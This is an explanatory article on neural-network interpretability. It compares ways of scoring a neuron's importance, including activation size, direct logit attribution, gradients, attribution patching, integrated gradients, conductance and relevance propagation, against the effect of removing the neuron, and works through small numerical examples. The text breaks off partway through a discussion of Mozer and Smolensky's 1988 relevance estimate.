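# Whether a neuron's importance tracks its contribution to a network's output

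## Neurons, outputs and three measures of importance

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A large network has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Engineers who want a smaller network that needs less computation look for neurons they can remove. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, want to know which neurons to study first. Both groups usually begin by ranking the neurons, often by how much each one adds to the output, and treat the highest-ranked neurons as the important ones. Whether that is right depends on how a neuron affects the output and on what "important" means.

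A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. Each connection from the neuron to the next layer also has a weight, and it passes on the activation multiplied by that weight. A very active neuron with tiny outgoing weights can therefore pass on less than a less active neuron with large ones.

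Authors define "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word for any single number in the output of any component, which gives 768 neurons for a layer of BERT base, an early language model, and 64 for one of its attention heads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use it only for a number that has just come out of a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The reason for the narrower definition is that, without such a function, one could rotate the whole list of numbers, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and get exactly the same output, so there is no particular reason to treat any single entry as a unit. A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately prevents this. In a language model, the neurons in the narrower sense are the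 entries in the hidden layer of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many authors call a "feed-forward network".

### From activations to logits

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, whose attention heads move information between positions, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, so neither block overwrites the vector.

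The MLP block adds the sum of its neurons' contributions to the residual stream. Each neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its vector of outgoing weights, which is as long as the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, analyzed these contributions neuron by neuron in GPT-2, whose 12-layer version has 3,072 neurons per layer and about 36,000 in all. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model from Meta, has 14,336 per layer. Models like this one compute the activation differently, by multiplying two weighted sums after one of them has gone through a nonlinear function. The outgoing step is the same, and *Weight Patching* (2026) also writes it as activation times outgoing vector.

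After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, which roughly means rescaling the vector to a standard size. It then computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is the raw score for that token as the next piece of text. To do this, it multiplies the normalised vector, entry by entry, with a vector that belongs to the token, and adds up the products. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

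Since the stream is a sum, each logit splits into parts, and Ferrando and colleagues give the part that belongs to one neuron:

direct contribution = activation × (outgoing vector · token vector)

The dot again means multiplying entry by entry and summing. The bracket is a single number that does not depend on the input, so it acts as a plain outgoing weight. If it is negative, an active neuron lowers the token's score. The bracket differs from token to token, so a neuron has a separate direct contribution for every token in the vocabulary and can raise one token's score while lowering another's.

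Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a neuron added 2 to every logit, its direct contribution to each token's logit would be 2, but the probabilities would not change. Researchers therefore often measure the difference between two logits, such as those of a right and a wrong answer.

Normalisation causes more trouble, and the formula above leaves it out or treats it as a fixed multiplier. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. Every component contributes to this number. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the scale as a separate factor, so that the logits split into one term per component. The split is exact only for the run that produced the scale, because removing a neuron changes the scale and therefore all the other terms.

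### What researchers have called importance

The measure that takes the least compute is the size of the activation, which requires only running the model and recording numbers. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026), a method for speeding up language models, computes an "importance score" for each neuron from its activation size relative to the others, combined over many tokens, and drops the neurons with low scores. *SelectInfer* (2026), which aims to fit language models onto small devices, sums each neuron's absolute activations over a set of texts and lists the neurons in decreasing order of importance.

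Activation size ignores a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, even when the neuron lowers the output, so activation size cannot show the direction of its influence. One refinement is to multiply the activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing vector. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) does this on the grounds that activation alone shows how strongly a neuron responds, not how much it changes what comes next. Geva and colleagues use the same product to identify the dominant neurons in each layer. The product measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, but not whether the addition affects a particular token's logit. A long vector at right angles to the token's vector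 adds nothing to that logit. The direct contribution also accounts for the angle between the two vectors.

Weights alone do not reliably show a neuron's importance either. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), the average size of a neuron's weights did not correlate with its importance to performance in networks with barely enough neurons for their task. The correlation was stronger in networks with neurons to spare and in those trained under a penalty on large weights. *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988) had already listed reasons why a neuron with large outgoing weights might matter little. Its effects may cancel one another, or the neurons that receive them may already be near their limit or have small outgoing weights. And if the neuron's activation hardly varies, a constant could replace it.

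Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. This is a removal effect. Researchers usually measure it by ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input and running the rest of the network again. The simplest such value is zero. The neuron's average activation is another option, and the choice can affect the result. Removal effects can also be measured on outputs other than error. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the causal effect of a neuron as the probability of an answer at the neuron's actual activation minus the probability when the activation is set to zero. The same paper notes that a model with millions of neurons needs a separate run for each one, which is much of the reason researchers rank neurons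 by measures that take less computation.

In a transformer, removing a neuron also slightly changes the residual stream that every later attention head and neuron receives, so their outputs change slightly too. The neuron's direct contribution doesn't include these later changes. Ferrando and colleagues call the whole change in the output the total effect, and the part that runs straight from a component to the logits the direct effect. For a neuron in an early layer, the direct effect may be a small fraction of the total.

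No single measure of importance has become standard. In November 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) still compared eight ways of scoring neurons for the single task of finding groups of neurons that work together.

### How much the claim asserts

The claim that importance tracks contribution can mean several things, some harder to satisfy than others. For now, importance means the removal effect, counted as positive when removing the neuron lowers the output.

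- **Same ratios.** A neuron that adds three times as much as another costs three times as much to remove.
- **Same order.** A neuron that adds more costs more to remove, by whatever margin.
- **Same sign.** Removing a neuron that pushes the output up brings the output down, and the reverse.

If the neurons' importance is proportional to their contributions, with a positive multiplier, then the two also match in order and sign. Matching order doesn't guarantee matching signs, or vice versa. Suppose two neurons add 6 and 2 to the output. If removing the first lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 1, the order is right but the second neuron's sign is wrong. If removing the first lowers the output by 1 and removing the second lowers it by 4, both signs are right but the order is wrong.

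The version someone needs depends on the task. Mozer and Smolensky's trimming procedure repeatedly removes the least relevant unit and retrains the network, and they note that it uses only the order of the scores. They add that the magnitudes might also help, since a jump in the lowest score could warn that further trimming will do damage. Someone claiming that ten neurons account for 80 percent of an answer needs the ratios between scores. Someone steering a model by strengthening chosen neurons needs the sign above all. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the weight of ten neurons' additions, which could not have worked if those additions had promoted toxic text.

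### When the claim is exactly true

Let the output *y* be a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of activations:

*y* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Neuron *i* contributes *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ to the output *y*. Setting its activation to zero while leaving the others unchanged changes the output to *y* − *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, so the removal effect equals the contribution. The two measures therefore agree in ratio, order and sign for every neuron and every input.

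In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a stronger result about a network's input features. The scores from the methods they studied match the effect of removing features, for every possible set of features, if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The same algebra applies to hidden neurons. They give the example of a model that forecasts capital from two investments as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000, even though the second has almost ten times the weight.

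Linearity in the activations is a weaker requirement than linearity in the input. A network with one hidden layer meets it if the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, even if the neurons are nonlinear. A transformer's logits are also linear in the activations of its last MLP block if the normalisation scale is held fixed. The result fails when a nonlinear function is applied to the sum, or when removing one neuron changes another's activation. It also requires that a removed neuron's activation be replaced with zero.

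### Two neurons and a cap

A small example shows the effect of applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Neuron 1 has activation 2 and outgoing weight 3. Neuron 2 has activation 5 and outgoing weight 0.4. Neuron 1 therefore adds 6 to the sum and neuron 2 adds 2, so ranking them by activation size reverses their order by contribution. In one version of the network the output is the sum, 8, and in the other the output is capped at 5.

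| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 5 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 0.4 |
| Contribution to the sum | 6 | 2 |
| Cost of removal, plain sum | 6 | 2 |
| Cost of removal, output capped at 5 | 3 | 0 |

With the cap in place, removing neuron 1 leaves a sum of 2, so the output falls from 5 to 2. Removing neuron 2 leaves a sum of 6, which is still above the cap, so the output stays at 5. The two effects are no longer in a ratio of three to one, and neuron 2 now appears to do nothing.

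Neuron 2 does do something. If neuron 1 had an activation of 1 on some other input, the sum would be exactly 5 and removing neuron 2 would lower the output by the full 2. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a similar small network. Its output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1, so when both inputs equal 1, setting either to zero doesn't change the output. They conclude that removal may underestimate the importance of features whose contribution has saturated, meaning that increasing it further makes no difference.

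A cap on the output can make two neurons tie in importance, but it cannot reverse their order. Removing the larger contribution always leaves the smaller sum, and if the output never falls as the sum rises, a smaller sum cannot produce a higher output. A reversal requires something else, such as a later neuron whose activation changes when an earlier one is removed, and deep networks have many later neurons.

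On one view, a neuron's importance is what it adds to the output, so neuron 2 gets some of the credit for the capped output of 5, though it is hard to divide that credit fairly. On another, importance is how much the output changes when the neuron is removed, so neuron 2 has none on this input. A third view assigns importance to groups of neurons. This view suits the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, which favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has little effect on the prediction, but removing several can disrupt it badly.

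## The view that a neuron matters as much as it adds to the output

On this view, a neuron matters to an output to the extent that the output came from it. Suppose two neurons each add 5 to a sum, and the network caps its output at 5. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 5, so judging by removal alone would imply that neither mattered, although the whole output came from them. Crediting each with 2.5 seems closer to the truth.

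The view also has practical advantages. A contribution score starts from the network as it ran on a given input, whereas ablation can put the network into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give this as a drawback of setting neurons to zero. Most contribution scores also have a sign, which separates the neurons that promote an answer from those that suppress it. The scores from some methods add up to the output, so one can calculate what share of an answer came from a given group of neurons. Removal effects generally lack this summation property, which many papers call completeness. In the example with activations of 2 and 5, outgoing weights of 3 and 0.4 and a cap at 5, the removal effects were 3 and 0, which add up to 3, while the output was 5.

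Some contribution scores also take much less computation than ablating neurons one by one. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. Ablating them one by one would take 2.7 billion runs of the model, while these scores need three passes for all of them.

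No method has all these advantages at once.

### Activation and outgoing weight

The simplest score is the activation, *a*. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, include it among six scores for a language model they trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from patients' records. Their units are entries of the model's last layer, not MLP neurons. They treat a unit's raw activation as "proportional to its importance in the output", assuming that the output is linear in that layer.

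Linearity alone doesn't justify measuring a neuron's contribution by its activation, because contributions are proportional to activations only if all the outgoing weights are equal. This problem has a limited effect on the clinical study, because the study combines the activation score with the five others in a weighted average.

Multiplying the activation by the outgoing weight repairs the linear case. In a transformer, the same step gives the direct contribution to a logit, and researchers call the method direct logit attribution. With the normalisation scale written out, the formula is

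score = *a* × (**d** · **u**) / *s*

where **d** is the neuron's outgoing vector, **u** the token's vector (with any fixed multipliers of the normalisation folded in) and *s* the scale recorded on that run. Someone who has run the model once needs only one more multiplication per neuron. The scores are signed, and together with the parts that belong to the attention heads and the input token (and to any constants in the model) they add up to the logit, though only as long as *s* stays fixed.

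Measuring only direct contributions to the output can understate the importance of early neurons. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found neurons for Dallas in layers 0 and 5 and neurons that promote "Austin" in layers 30 and 31. If the early neurons affect the output by activating later ones, direct logit attribution credits that effect to the later neurons. This may be acceptable for identifying which neurons wrote the word, but it is a poor guide to which neurons the model used to arrive at it.

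### Gradients and attribution patching

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount and the network recomputes everything that comes after. One backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, gives this rate for every neuron in the network. The score is then

score = *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

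where *y* is the output. When *y* is a weighted sum of activations, the gradient is the outgoing weight and the score is the contribution. For a neuron in an early layer, the gradient takes in every route through later heads and neurons, so the Dallas neurons get credit for their indirect effects as well.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, apply this score to seven open-weight models, with the probability of the target answer as the output. They count entries in the attention blocks as neurons too. They chose the score because more exact methods need several passes per example, which takes a lot of computation when every neuron in a model of up to 20 billion parameters needs a score. They describe the score as an estimate of how far the probability would fall if the activation went to zero, extrapolated linearly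 from the slope at the present activation.

Zero is often an odd thing to compare with. Activation patching compares two prompts instead. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change without making the replacement:

score = (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*y*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the activation on the original prompt, *a*′ is the activation on the other prompt, and the gradient comes from the original run. Computing the score takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Setting *a*′ to zero gives the score that Onami and colleagues use, with its sign reversed.

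Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to score single MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each of their 46 tasks had pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They measured the output as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the alternative one. A positive score means that the neuron's original activation favours the original answer. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two problems and the output is sensitive to that activation, so a neuron that is equally active on both sums scores zero, even if the model couldn't add at all without it.

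How much weight to give such a score depends on whether one treats it as an estimate of something else or as a measure in its own right. Kramár and colleagues use "contribution" for the measured effect of the replacement, and they treat attribution patching as a quick estimate of that effect. They use the estimates to choose which neurons to actually patch, starting with the largest. Han and colleagues also follow their ranking with ablations. If the score is an estimate, it is wrong whenever it disagrees with the measurement. A defender of the contribution view would say that the score and the measurement capture different things and can both be right. That defence is hard to make for a straight-line estimate of a replacement's effect, but easier for scores that divide up the whole output.

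Averaging a neuron's scores over many prompts is one of several ways an estimate can go wrong. If a neuron adds 3 to the output on half the prompts and subtracts 3 on the other half, its average score is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging, which loses the sign. Onami and colleagues average the signed scores and keep the neurons with the highest averages, which preserves the direction but misses neurons whose scores cancel out.

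Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron ranks far too low. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, estimates the effect each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This needs one backward pass per layer, still far fewer than one run per neuron.

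The remaining error comes from curvature. Attribution patching uses the slope at *a* all the way to *a*′, but the slope may change along the way. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for how fast the slope changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) keeps the formula and uses real patching where it matters most. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had already found only a weak correlation with real patching for connections between components.

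### Saturation

The capped example is an extreme case of a changing slope. Since the sum of 8 is 3 above the cap, a tiny change in either activation has no effect on the output, and both gradients are 0. Activation times gradient is then 0 for both neurons, so it accounts for none of the output of 5.

This is another case of saturation, where the output depends on the neurons but no longer responds to small changes in them. The gradient correctly indicates that the output would not change if neuron 1's activation fell from 2 to 1.9. But it contains no information about what would happen at 0.5, where the sum is only 3.5 and any further reduction changes the output.

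Saturation also occurs in real networks. An attention head passes its scores for different positions through a softmax, and when nearly all its attention already goes to one position, small changes to those scores have almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important components for this reason. These components were the vectors a head uses to work out where to attend, not neurons. To correct the problem, they recomputed the attention weights exactly and used gradients only from there on.

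The softmax at the end of a language model has the same effect on probabilities. A token's probability *p* rises with its logit at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). This rate is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999, so every neuron's gradient is about 250 times smaller merely because the model is confident. A score based on the answer's probability, averaged over many questions, therefore gives more weight to those on which the model was uncertain. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, compute their scores from the output before the softmax to avoid such effects.

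The gradient can also overstate a neuron's contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a neuron that has no influence until its activation passes 1, after which the output is the activation minus 1. At an activation of 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so activation times gradient is 1.1, eleven times the entire output.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

If the slope at the end point is misleading, one can use the slopes along the whole way there. That is the idea of integrated gradients, a method originally meant for the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image. It needs a baseline, an input that stands for no information. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image, or for text a vector of zeros. The method moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line and collects the gradients on the way:

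IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

*F* is the network's output, *x* the input, *x*′ the baseline, and *α* the fraction of the way from *x*′ to *x*. The integral is the average gradient along the line, so the score of pixel *i* is the change in its value from baseline to input, times that average.

The two neurons of the capped example can be treated as the inputs, with zero as the baseline. At fraction *α* their activations are 2*α* and 5*α*, and their weighted sum is 8*α*, which reaches the cap of 5 at *α* = 0.625. Neuron 1 has a gradient of 3 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average gradient is 1.875 and its score is 2 × 1.875 = 3.75. Neuron 2 has an average gradient of 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25, so its score is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The scores add up to 5, the actual output, and keep the three-to-one ratio that the contributions had before the cap.

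This division depends on the choice to raise both activations together. If neuron 1 had risen first, it would have brought the output up to the cap by itself and received all 5 of the credit, leaving none for neuron 2. If neuron 2 had risen first, it would have received 2 and neuron 1 the other 3. The total is 5 each time, so the summation property doesn't determine which division is right.

Moving each neuron separately, with the other held at its actual activation, changes the scores to 3 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, which are exactly the removal effects. They match because, in any network, if only one activation moves, adding up the slopes gives the change in the output between the start and the end. So the first two views of importance are closer than they seem. In this example, they differ only in whether the neurons move from the baseline together or one at a time.

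Dhamdhere and colleagues carried integrated gradients over from inputs to hidden neurons. As the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, each pixel affects the output through many neurons, and the conductance of a neuron is the part of this effect that passes through it. For a neuron with activation *y*, summed over all inputs,

Cond(*y*) = Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*) × (∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*) d*α*

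The formula looks expensive, since it asks for the effect of every input on every neuron. In their implementation it was, and they limited one comparison to 100 images because of it. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that most of the work is unnecessary. Along the straight line, *xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′ is just the rate at which input *i* changes with *α*. Multiply it by ∂*y*/∂*xᵢ* and sum over all the inputs, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. The inputs drop out:

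Cond(*y*) = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*) × (d*y*/d*α*) d*α*

This is integrated gradients again, now applied to the neuron along the path its activation takes as the input moves in a straight line. The general method for such paths is called path integrated gradients. In practice, one moves from the baseline to the input in steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and adds up the products.

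The second form also makes the summation property easy to see. By the chain rule, the products for all the neurons in a layer sum to the rate at which the output changes. Integrating this rate gives *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the output minus the output at the baseline. The total is the same for every layer, so adding conductances across layers would count the same output more than once. The proof assumes that everything passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons add up to only the part of the change in output that goes through that block.

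Conductance works in cases where the simpler scores fail. It is zero for a neuron that the output doesn't depend on, and for one whose activation doesn't change along the path. For the neuron with a threshold of 1 and an activation of 1.1, it gives the correct score of 0.1. Multiplying by the change in activation matters as much as the averaging does. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with an earlier score, internal influence, which integrates the gradient alone. If a neuron's activation is −1 and the output equals that activation, the gradient is +1, so internal influence gives the neuron a positive score even though it made the output negative.

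Conductance, however, divides up the output's difference from its baseline value, not the whole output. Suppose the baseline in the capped example has activations of 1 and 5 instead of zero. The sum has already reached the cap, so the output doesn't change as the sum rises to 8, and both neurons score zero. Those scores are correct, because the output is no higher than at the baseline. Most of the inputs between a black image and a photograph are unnatural, so conductance is open to the same objection that defenders of contribution scores raise against the unnatural states created by ablation.

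The other drawback is that conductance is slow to compute. In a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, it took 564 seconds with ten steps, though they note that better batching would have helped. DeepLIFT, the method from the 2017 paper on propagating activation differences, took about 15 seconds. It compares the network's activations on the input with those on a reference input, and passes the difference in output back through the layers without computing an integral. Its scores also add up to that difference, but they depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

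Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and point out that recent benchmarks don't use it. One common variant also moves the input along a path, but it averages the neuron's gradient over the path and then multiplies that average by the neuron's total change in activation. This gives the same result as conductance if the activation grows at a constant rate. But if a neuron is inactive for most of the path and activates only once the output is saturated, its conductance is zero, while the variant multiplies its late activation by gradients from earlier in the path and so credits it with a rise in the output that happened before it activated.

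### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation satisfies the summation property without using a path. It works backwards from the output. Each unit passes its relevance, meaning its share of the output, to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. In the capped example, the method divides the output of 5 between the two neurons in the ratio 6 to 2, giving them 3.75 and 1.25.

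| Score in the capped example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Activation × outgoing weight | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both neurons together | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance propagation | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |

The agreement with integrated gradients arises because this small network has a single nonlinear step after the sum. In networks with many layers, the two generally differ.

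A rule for passing relevance back amounts to replacing the real network, for one input, with a simpler one that has the same activations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines such rules for transformers. They freeze three things at their values from the original run: the divisor in the normalisation step, the weights with which an attention head mixes information from different positions, and part of the nonlinear function in the MLP block. In many models that function is the SiLU, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, because the factor also grows with the input. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the 1.76 to be shared out. With the factor frozen, the gradient is 0.88, and multiplying it by the input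 gives 1.76, the same as the output.

The remaining step is the multiplication of two weighted sums that produces a neuron's activation in models such as Llama. Suppose the sums are 2 and 3 and the frozen factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. The gradient method credits each sum with the full 5.28, since the product would be zero without it. The total is then twice the activation, and in a deep network a path's score would double with every such block it passes through. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each of these products, which leaves 2.64 for each sum. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, multiplying activations by gradients in the simplified network satisfies the summation property.

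RelP takes the formula for attribution patching and puts the coefficient from relevance propagation, *ρ*, where the gradient was:

score = (*a*′ − *a*) × *ρ*

RelP still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that it matches real patching more closely than attribution patching does, but they scored the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to single MLP neurons, where it needs one backward pass, compared with the ten they used for integrated gradients. They compute it either for a pair of prompts or with zero as the baseline. The proof applies to the version with zero. For a pair, the coefficients come from only one prompt, and nothing ensures that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

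The summation property makes it possible to select neurons by their share of the output, which would be meaningless for scores with no fixed total, such as raw activations. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues took the sum of the five highest logits as the output and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of that sum. This left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

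A neuron may affect the output by changing what an attention head attends to, but it gets no credit for this when the attention weights are frozen. Researchers also have some choice over the propagation rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list three for ordinary linear layers alone, one of which favours positive contributions over negative ones. Two researchers can therefore run relevance propagation on the same network and get different scores. Conductance leaves less room for this, because its formula determines the scores once they have agreed on a baseline and a straight line from it.

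### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (March 2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues proposed looking for patterns in neurons' contributions to the output, rather than in their activations, where researchers usually look. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between a unit's receptive field, the inputs it responds to, and its projective field, its effect on what comes later. An activation reflects only the receptive field. For example, a unit that detects edges responds to edges in the background of a photograph and to edges of the object the network is naming, and its activation doesn't distinguish between them.

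Their method, CODEC, is applied mostly to the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each channel applies the same detector at every position in the image, so it consists of many neurons. The method has two main steps. The first uses integrated gradients, with ten steps from baseline to input, to compute how much each position contributed to the network's top logit, then adds up the results for each channel. Doing this for 50,000 images gives a table of contributions by channel and image. In the second step, a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active parts, breaks the table into "modes", or sets of channels that tend to contribute together.

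ResNet-50's activations are never negative, but its contributions can be, so measuring contributions revealed a pattern that activations hide. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly for the answer at some positions tended to contribute strongly against it at others. In later layers this link weakened, and channels contributed more consistently in one direction. At every layer, contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so a channel can be highly active and still have little to do with the decision.

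The contribution modes also lined up better with the network's categories, especially in the middle layers, even though Melander and colleagues had not given the autoencoder any category labels. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the modes for "black widow", ruined the network's recognition of black widow spiders and hardly affected other categories. When the channels were chosen from activation modes, more of them had to be removed to get the same effect. The autoencoder rebuilt the tables of contributions and activations about equally well, so the advantage doesn't come from contributions being easier to compress.

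That is good evidence for preferring contributions over activations, at least for choosing channels in an image classifier. It is weaker evidence that importance is the same thing as contribution, because Melander and colleagues judged the channels by the effect of removing them. They also built the modes from positive contributions alone, leaving out the negative ones that were supposed to reveal which channels work against an answer. A vision transformer gave similar results, though the removals were less effective. For language models, they have so far studied only how the method scales.

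## The view that a neuron matters as much as its removal costs

A second view defines importance by the removal test that Melander and colleagues applied to their channels. Mozer and Smolensky argued for this view in 1988. They said that someone who asks whether a unit matters really wants to know how well the network would do without it, and that the unit's weights are only a clue to that.

A large contribution can be a misleading clue to a neuron's importance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and passes it through two weights of 5, so that two later neurons each receive 20. Mozer and Smolensky list four reasons, any of which could make this contribution unimportant. The two effects may cancel, the later neurons may be near their limit, or their outgoing weights may be close to zero. The first neuron's activation may also be about 4 on every input, in which case one could delete it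 and add 20 to each later neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum.

Running the network without the neuron detects cancellation, saturation and weak onward connections, because every later neuron recomputes its activation. Constant activity is harder to handle, because setting the neuron's output to zero takes away the constant 20 that later neurons received from it. The network may then fail badly, even though the neuron carried no information about the input.

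### From a gate to a gradient

To avoid running the network again for every unit, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each one, a number *α* that multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. At *α* = 1 the unit works normally, and at *α* = 0 it has no influence. With *E* for the network's error,

relevance = *E*(*α* = 0) − *E*(*α* = 1)

They estimated this difference from the slope of the error at *α* = 1. If the error followed a straight line all the way down to *α* = 0, it would change by minus the slope:

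relevance ≈ −∂*E*/∂*α*, taken at *α* = 1

The later neurons receive *α* times the activation *a*. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to *α* is therefore *a* times the slope with respect to what they receive, which at *α* = 1 is just the activation:

relevance ≈ −*a* × ∂*E*/∂*a*

This formula is activation times gradient, with the error in place of the output. It has a minus sign because a useful neuron lowers the error. One backward pass gives the estimate for every neuron. Many researchers now measure contribution with a formula that was already used in 1988 to estimate how much removing a neuron would raise the error.

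Mozer and Smolensky compared the estimate with the effect of actually removing units in a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. They scored the inputs, not the hidden unit. Input A always matched the correct output, while B, C and D had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with that output, so the network needed only A. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weight from B was still 1.23, more than a third of A's 3.15. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, but removing any other input made almost no difference. The estimate was also much higher for A, at 0.46, than for the other inputs, which scored between −0.03 and 0.01.

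The estimate therefore identified the right input but put the effect of removing it at less than a tenth of the true figure. Saturation is a likely reason. Activations in this network ran from −1 to 1, and training pushed the output towards one of these limits, where the activation function is nearly flat.

The order of the estimates was enough to decide what to trim. In another test, a network had to sort trains into two groups using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was sufficient. Repeatedly removing the input with the lowest estimate and retraining the network left one of those pairs in all 100 runs. Random removal would have done so 9.5 percent of the time.

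### Why the slope fails near the target

The estimate could also rank units in the wrong order. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. One hidden unit learned the rule, which accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other learned the exception. Removing the rule unit should increase the error far more. But when they used the squared error, the usual measure in training, the estimate was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit.

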